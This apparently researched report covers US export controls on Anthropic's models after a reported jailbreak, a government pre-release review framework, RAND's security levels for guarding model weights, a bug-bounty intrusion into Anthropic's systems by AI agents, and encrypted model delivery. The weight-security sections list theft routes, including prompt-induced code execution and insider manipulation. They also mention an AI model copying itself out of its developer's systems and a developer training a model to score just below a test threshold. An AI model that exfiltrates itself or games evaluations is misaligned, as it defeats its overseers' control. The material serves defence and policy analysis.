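The June 12 letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

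The second ground is a poor match for what the letter did. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it says that requiring a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, is unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

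The first ground avoids this problem because it names no countries. But both grounds require an export, and lawyers have suggested three things that might count as one.

| What the government might control | Whom it would affect | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives the file, and foreign employees who handle it | Well, because the file is the technology |
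| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if the answer helps someone build or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user sees only answers |

In its letter, BIS chose the broadest of these, use of the model itself. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. An agency can change how it interprets its rules, but BIS did so here in a private letter to one company, without publishing an explanation.

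Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that an agency may already have.

The government could argue that AI models differ from ordinary cloud software because a foreign laboratory with access could distil the model and so obtain the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse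 engineering does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat a release. This is a good argument about the wording of the rule, although distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy most software.

Controlling particular answers would avoid the argument about release, since a user plainly receives the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the letter named the two models and identified no controlled answers, or controlled items that the answers would help someone make. To justify blocking every answer on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones.

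The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the law that authorizes the sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, so the order barred them from the tool they used for their work. On June 23 the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers and restricted informational materials.

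Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the company's lawyers, who said every business building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but the dismissal did leave the legal question open. The government never had to defend its reading of "export" before a judge, and it could send a similar letter again.

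BIS has since regulated a different kind of remote access. On November 15 it issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips and servers, intended to stop people from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Renting such hardware lets someone train their own model, which sending questions to Claude does not, so the rule does not settle whether using a finished model is an export. But it shows that BIS is willing to control remote use and can do so through a published rule that applies to everyone.

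### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted because of a reported jailbreak of Fable. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon and the export order as a reluctant last resort.

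Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models for having one would stop nearly all new releases.

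Neither side published enough for outsiders to check who was right about the jailbreak. But the order is hard to defend even if the government's account is correct. It left Americans free to use the model, and a jailbreak that works for a Canadian programmer would also work for an American criminal. A flaw in Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos, which Anthropic already gave to vetted partners without some of those safeguards. A better reason to include Mythos would be that foreign intelligence services might get access through a partner or supplier. The leak in April showed that strangers could get access this way, but a worldwide ban by nationality is a very broad response to that risk.

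Some commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it.

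### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices requested, but did not order, that OpenAI initially give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

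OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it launched GPT-5.6 Sol for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in a statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and the model was available to the public by August.

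The request weakens the theory that officials were interested only in Anthropic. It doesn't fully resolve the complaint, because OpenAI could plan a staged launch while Anthropic had to shut down two models within hours. Some of that difference may be because OpenAI had been showing the government its model since before the Anthropic order.

### The review framework

The June 2 order gave officials 60 days to turn such improvised requests into a regular process. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

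The first step is to find out whether a model is powerful enough to qualify. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends classified networks, tests the model's advanced cyber abilities with a classified set of benchmarks. If the model passes a threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.

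The developer may then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order calls for protecting the developer's intellectual property and guarding against leaks by government insiders.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The order's stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it calls for better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

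WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* emphasises that the developer keeps control of the release date and that the government has no veto. The law firm also expects parts of the scheme to appear in government contracts, which could make staying out expensive for a company that wants to sell to federal agencies.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. They briefed invited companies on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that everyone else would have to guess at the details. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still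 secret.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks classified. An attacker could learn from them which abilities the NSA fears most, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. An attacker would seem to gain less from knowing how a hospital can apply to become a trusted partner or how a developer can challenge a decision. Large companies that attended the briefing have an advantage over smaller competitors because they can plan their releases around these rules.

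The framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). They said it would focus on the top American products, which open models did not yet match. The US government also has little influence over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models. But it would be especially useful for the government to see an American open model before release, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

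### Who approves the partners

In July CNBC reported that the White House would decide which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak. CNBC's two sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the lists of organisations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One of the sources said approval would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds.

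A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That reply leaves open whether the government decides who receives a model, because it can let the developer set the release date and still choose the recipients. The executive order states that the government will help select partners, and Lutnick's June 26 letter had already determined who could use Mythos 5. But the order describes the selection as a collaboration and gives the government no way to punish a developer that uses its own list.

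A developer might still hesitate to do so, because the June order showed that the Commerce Department could switch off a model with a letter, whether or not a court would eventually have upheld the order. A company deciding whether to accept the government's view of its partner list has to consider that risk, even if nobody mentions it.

The recipients may be no better informed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reported confusion about who had it. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can at least read the company's requirements and reapply.

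### Allies, the European Union and China

The June order treated citizens of NATO allies the same as citizens of Russia. European organisations that had recently gained access to Mythos lost it overnight, and the June 26 exemption went to American organisations. The ban ended when the order was withdrawn, but foreign customers have no published guarantee that it will not return. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the new framework. The European Union declined to comment to Axios.

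*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access. It objects that a small group now decides those levels as a matter of national security, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. Without a shared standard, each developer also has to negotiate with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a risk is in a weak position to refuse.

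The analysis also warns that other countries will respond by building their own models or by relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Countries already had reasons to do this before June 2026, including cost and language, so the order is probably one influence among several. But a government that has just seen the US government switch off a closed model has an obvious reason to want an open one running on its own country's computers.

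RUSI contrasts the American framework with the European Union's AI Act. Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with independent experts if it chooses. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than any in the American executive order, but they are in a published law, and a developer can challenge their use in court. They also serve a different purpose, since they let the Commission decide that a model is unfit for the European market, but the Act does not have it maintain a list of approved customers.

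The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is also their regulator.

China's main rules concern what its own public may use. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

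## Guarding the weights inside the developer's own systems

A developer can vet every customer and still lose control of a model if someone copies its weights. Running the stolen copy is cheap. RAND (2024) estimated the cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens for a leading model.

The developer has two advantages in guarding the weights. A leading model's weights can fill terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), so copying them takes time and is easier to notice than copying a password. Most employees also never need to read the weights file, even if they use the model all day. The model's design is much harder to guard because an engineer can memorize it.

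### Controlling who can touch the weights

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each employee only the permissions their job requires. Companies usually assign permissions by role. Someone in human resources can open the salary system and an engineer can open the code they work on, but neither can access the weights.

A password plus a code sent by text message stops casual attackers, but a convincing fake login page can capture both. For anything that involves the weights, RAND recommends that employees use a hardware security key and verify their identity again if more than a minute or so has passed since the last check.

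A hardware key doesn't stop a dishonest employee who has one, so developers can also require approval from several people. RAND recommends requiring two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve copying the full weights to a new data centre. These rules fail if someone can bypass them, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files without the usual software. For stronger protection, RAND also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

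An audit log records which account used the weights and when. A thief would want to erase it, so the developer keeps it in a system where people can add entries but not change or delete them. For stronger protection, the developer can send the entries through a one-way hardware link to a separate network. Logs mostly help the developer notice and investigate a theft. They may also deter employees who know someone reads them.

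These controls protect only the copies the security team knows about. If a researcher leaves a spare copy on a forgotten server, a thief can take that one. RAND therefore recommends keeping the weights in a few central places and preventing employees from making their own copies.

Staff need to use the model, but the developer has to keep them from copying its weights. One way is to provide access through an interface that accepts only certain operations. A tester sends text and gets text back. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model can pass data through it and send corrections back, but can't run other code next to the weights. The security team has to check each operation, because one that looks harmless can leak the model. For example, if a function returns a single weight, someone can call it repeatedly until they have all of them.

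For research that needs custom code, RAND suggests a server that accepts code and data freely but sends very little out, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. For the most open-ended work, researchers can go to a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. They can run any code there and see as much output as they like, but such rooms are expensive and hard to provide for a large staff.

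RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the server with limited output, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies of the weights. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would make the number matter less, but many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings, give the user full access to the weights.

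Background checks help to screen employees, but a foreign agent may trick an honest employee into helping, and the employee may never learn who they helped. The agent can pretend to be campaigning for more openness or for slower AI development, depending on what the employee already believes.

### RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, several AI companies had promised stronger security for more dangerous models without specifying concrete measures. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common scale for security. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies.

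The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable governments. They also listed 38 ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors. For most of these, they found evidence of use in real attacks.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
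| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run code |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
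| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Getting in through a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The experts helped score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

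RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. It generally assigned a measure against an attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, two-step logins, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
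| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on all output, protection of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully disconnected network or special tamper-proof hardware |

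The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, the developer also needs independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a government may know about many unreported software flaws.

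The scale is more reliable at SL1 and SL2, where the experts mostly agreed, than at the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Most experts also scored only a minority of the vectors, so each published score is a rough judgement of where opinion centred. The public record of attacks is little help in resolving the disagreement, because several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

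The scale still helps companies find gaps. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Spending more on one category also can't make up for a gap in another, since better software, for example, does little against someone who can walk into the data centre.

### The draft standard for SL5

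RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that best practice at leading developers still falls short of it. The task force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

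In March 2026 the task force published a preliminary draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and government support. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

Under the draft standard, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to any outside network. The weights stay in smaller isolated areas of that network, called Weight Enclaves. Each is a group of servers, much larger than the hardware enclaves built into chips. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, which prevents researchers from experimenting freely with the weights. They have more freedom to experiment on the rest of the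 network.

The physical rules come from US standards for handling secret intelligence. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out of the rooms. Employees enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may be inside alone. At least two people must also approve critical operations on the weights.

Each isolated area must fit inside one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying the data between buildings once a day, but call the idea speculative.

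The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough. A government can draw on intelligence files and legal powers that a company lacks, so the draft says developers may need government help. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as another kind of insider threat. The draft has no measures specifically for this yet, but many of the defences against foreign governments would also help.

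### What an egress limit can and cannot do

An egress limit works because weights are large. At 1 gigabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days, which gives the security team over two weeks to notice.

A thief may not need to take all two terabytes. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief can round the weights to 4 bits and take a file a quarter of the size, and RAND says the model may still work well. The table compares the two rates above with three of RAND's example limits.

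| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for a 500-gigabyte compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4, all connections) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3, research server) | 570 years | 143 years |

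The SL5 limit seems loose compared with the others, but several people have to review anything that leaves the isolated network. Part of a model may be useful by itself, and compression may improve, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

A developer that uses individual quotas also needs a limit on the total, because small allowances can add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. A single thief would need about 167 years to remove 2 terabytes this way, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes in a year. That is more than the compressed copy, and far more than 1% of the weights a year, which is RAND's example of a total limit for this kind of server.

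Egress limits work much less well for a popular public service. Suppose a service sends out 100 million answers a day, each with 2 kilobytes of text. That is 200 gigabytes a day, or 2 terabytes every ten days. A limit of 10 megabits per second allows only 108 gigabytes a day, so nearly half the answers would not get through. The service would use up the SL4 limit of 5% a year in half a day.

If the developer raises the limit enough to serve its customers, the connection is again fast enough to carry the weights out. A thief who sent out an extra 2 gigabytes a day, or 1% of normal traffic, could remove the compressed copy in 250 days, and the increase might look like an ordinary change in demand.

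A busy service therefore also has to check that the data going out are answers. At SL4, RAND wants all requests to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can query the model but can't run other programs. Monitoring software then checks for unusual traffic. A limit on outgoing data based on the size of the weights won't prevent distillation, which needs only genuine answers.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes a model much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that developers need other controls when this isn't true. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the isolated area. But their main example is a model that a company uses to automate its own AI research, and their network has no public-facing parts. The draft is therefore much more useful for a secret internal model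 than for one with millions of customers.

The experts RAND consulted had a heated debate about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different systems, since a research server can have a very strict limit but a public service can't.

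### Protecting know-how

An egress limit does almost nothing to protect know-how, because a better training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. In July 2026 RAND applied its approach to this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposes five "insight security levels", also matched to five classes of attacker.

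Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems have a complete method. For example, a team that prepares training data might not learn how another team speeds up training. Someone who bribes one employee then gets only part of the method.

The first two levels mostly extend normal company security and need-to-know sharing. The third adds formal classification, separate parts of the network and checks on suppliers. The top two can require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which methods deserve this treatment. That may be difficult, because researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will be valuable.

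In a recent criminal case, a former OpenAI engineer is accused of secretly planting a recording device in a restricted conference room, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). The FBI is investigating whether the engineer wanted to steal information for the Saudi government. The accusation has not been proved, but a recorder in a meeting room could capture a company's research plans without access to its network.

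### The levels developers aim for

Developers' safety frameworks usually state what a company will do once a model reaches a certain level of danger, so they reveal more about its aims than about its present security. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which uses RAND's scale, recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give major help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

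In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3, a security standard on its own scale, with the model Claude Opus 4. The measures included limits on outbound data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic designed the standard to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. ASL-3 was therefore fairly close to SL3 against outside attackers but weaker than SL3 against insiders.

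The European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, lets each company that signs it set its own security goal. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, so a company can follow the code without planning to withstand a foreign intelligence service. This minimum covers roughly the same attackers as SL3, but the code does not require the measures on RAND's list.

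These are all commitments by the companies, which are weaker evidence of security than a test by someone trying to break in.

### The October 2026 intrusion test

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The company, founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

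Yildirim, citing a draft report that The Washington Post had reviewed, writes that the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages through flaws in other companies' business software. Anthropic said that the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. Both accounts may be true, since Cathedral's 12-hour figure may cover only the route that worked.

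Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. The company said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations, source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

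The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Each company has an interest in its own account, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to defend.

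Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though the problem is difficult and common. The outsiders who used Mythos in April also got in partly through a supplier's access. RAND's SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer itself, which is a demanding standard for a company that makes sales software.

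The test is mildly encouraging about the weights because, if Anthropic's account is right, breaking into the office systems did not give the agents direct access to the model. But no public evidence shows how hard the agents tried to reach the weights, or whether a foreign intelligence service with more time would have failed. The result is more worrying for know-how. According to 凤凰网, the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect valuable methods to leak through messages like these, among other places.

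### Does isolation slow research too much?

Many researchers would object that strong isolation makes their work much slower. They need to examine a model, change something and try again, often many times a day. If each piece of code must first be tested and approved, an afternoon's experiment may take a week. Safety research could suffer too, because the tools for studying how models work often require full access to the weights. If these delays put a company behind its competitors, it may also lose the money that pays for security.

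RAND agrees that SL4 requires developers to give up much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Nobody seems to have measured the loss at a leading developer, so both sides are relying mainly on judgement.

The main reply is that only a small part of the work requires direct access to the weights. Most employees can use a narrow interface, and the few who need more can use a limited server or an isolated room. The draft standard also lets AI models run research experiments outside the isolated areas without full human review of the code. This is a good answer for protecting weights but a less convincing one for protecting know-how, because researchers need to talk to each other more than they need the weights file.

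Another reply is that developers can prepare for full isolation now and turn it on when their models become dangerous enough. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach because a company can't build shielded facilities or get new security features into chips at short notice. Preparing early costs money but does little to slow today's research. Developers would still have to decide when to turn the isolation on, and the first to do so would slow its own research while its competitors carried on as before.

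## Encrypting a model for delivery and running it in protected hardware

A developer's isolated network protects a model's weights only while they stay on it. An owner who runs the model in a rented cloud or a customer's data centre needs encryption in use, because someone else administers the machines and can usually copy decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to provide this by decrypting the weights only inside an enclave, and RAND's SL4 calls for this kind of protection. On current servers, the enclave is often a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one server. It can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never gets.

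### From the owner's computer to the customer's chip

Delivery takes six steps, and the owner has to trust different people at each.

1. The owner creates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. So far the owner has to trust only its own computers and staff.
2. The owner wraps the data key, which means encrypting it with a second key, the master key. A wrapped key is tiny and can travel with the file. For a new customer, the owner can wrap the same data key again instead of re-encrypting hundreds of gigabytes. Anyone who gets the master key can unlock the model, so the owner has to trust whoever stores it. This may be a key broker, a service that releases keys according to the owner's rules.
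3. The owner sends the file. The storage and network companies that carry it can't read the weights, so the owner doesn't have to trust them with the secret. They could lose or alter the file, but a digital signature lets the recipient detect any change.
4. The receiving machine starts an enclave and proves by attestation what is running there. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs a report containing that fingerprint. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, whom the owner now has to trust. The owner also has to know what the fingerprint of the right software looks like.
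5. The key broker compares the report with the owner's rules. If they match, it sends the key over an encrypted connection. The owner has to trust the broker's checks, and has to be sure that the connection ends in the same enclave that produced the report.
6. The software in the enclave unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights into protected memory. The owner has to trust this software not to write the weights anywhere else, and the chip to keep everyone out for as long as the model runs.

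If all six steps work, the owner doesn't have to trust the customer or the cloud company to keep the weights secret.

A large model also needs protection on its GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia extends the enclave to them. The GPU produces its own attestation report, and releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the checks succeed. The protection then covers the weights in the processor, in the GPU's memory and on the links between chips.

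### CryptoTensors, an encrypted file format

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) proposes a file format that automates much of this process. It extends Safetensors, a popular format from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each of the model's tensors, the tables of numbers that hold its weights. The rest of the file contains the numbers. A program can use the header to find and load one tensor without reading the whole file.

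Encrypting the whole file would hide the header and make this impossible. CryptoTensors therefore encrypts only the tensors. Each gets its own data key, and one master key wraps all the data keys. The format adds four fields to the header:

- the places where a program can find the master key and the key for checking the signature
- the wrapped data key for each encrypted tensor, with the other values needed to decrypt it
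- the access rules, one set for the program that loads the model and one for the key broker
- a digital signature over the header

The loading program first checks the signature and applies its own rules. It then sends the key broker the header and details of the machine, which can include an attestation report. The broker runs its own checks before it returns the master key. The broker's rules give better protection than the local ones because a skilled customer could alter the loading program to skip a check but can't alter the broker.

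The header grows by about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes in total for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. But the header stays readable, so anyone who copies the file can see the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

An owner can also encrypt only some of the tensors. This makes sense for a company that has fine-tuned a few layers of an open model, because the other layers are already public. It is much riskier for a model trained from scratch. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted 10% of the tensors in the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, saving the file took about 5% longer. They chose the tensors at random and measured only time and memory, so the test doesn't show how useful the unencrypted 90% would be to a thief.

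Encryption makes a model slower to load but not slower to run. With Hugging Face's Transformers software, Qwen3-32B took 21 seconds to load unencrypted and 108 seconds encrypted. With vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, the loading time rose from 8 to 112 seconds. In both programs, the model generated text at about the same speed with or without encryption. The longer loading time hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it could be a nuisance for a service that starts extra copies whenever demand rises.

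When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one 300-megabyte tensor, decryption took only 13.5% of the total. Copying the data and passing it to Python took nearly all the rest, and better software could probably speed up both steps.

CryptoTensors is designed to stop an attacker who has the whole file but none of the keys. It assumes a trustworthy key broker and leaves the protection of the broker and the distribution of keys out of scope. These are serious omissions, because someone who tricks the broker doesn't need to break the encryption. An approved customer can also copy the decrypted tensors, because CryptoTensors runs on an ordinary computer and keeps them in memory. To prevent this, the owner has to write a rule that releases the key only to an enclave. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests in ordinary software containers and left a complete system that uses enclaves for future work.

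Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can already run encrypted models, but only in particular file formats. According to Zhu and colleagues, many commercial deployments rely instead on private clouds or legal agreements. Mistral's leak in 2024 showed the weakness of relying on an agreement.

### Publishing the file and rationing the key

An encrypted file is useless without its key, so an owner could let anyone download it. Ali, Tiberti and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access*. The owner encrypts and signs a model, then uploads it to IPFS, a public network of computers that store and share files. A record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite, describes what the model does and gives its location.

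A requester posts a request for the model with their public key. If the owner approves, the owner encrypts the data key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it, and posts the result on the blockchain. The requester decrypts the data key, downloads the model, checks the signature and decrypts the file. The owner never has to send the model itself, and everyone can see which requests the owner approved.

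In 30 test runs with files of up to 100 megabytes, it typically took 1.5 milliseconds to wrap a key, 45 to encrypt a model and 330 to upload it. Recording one approval would have cost about $2.23 at Ethereum's prices but a fraction of a cent on the Polygon blockchain. The files were thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the upload times are a poor guide to how long the largest models would take.

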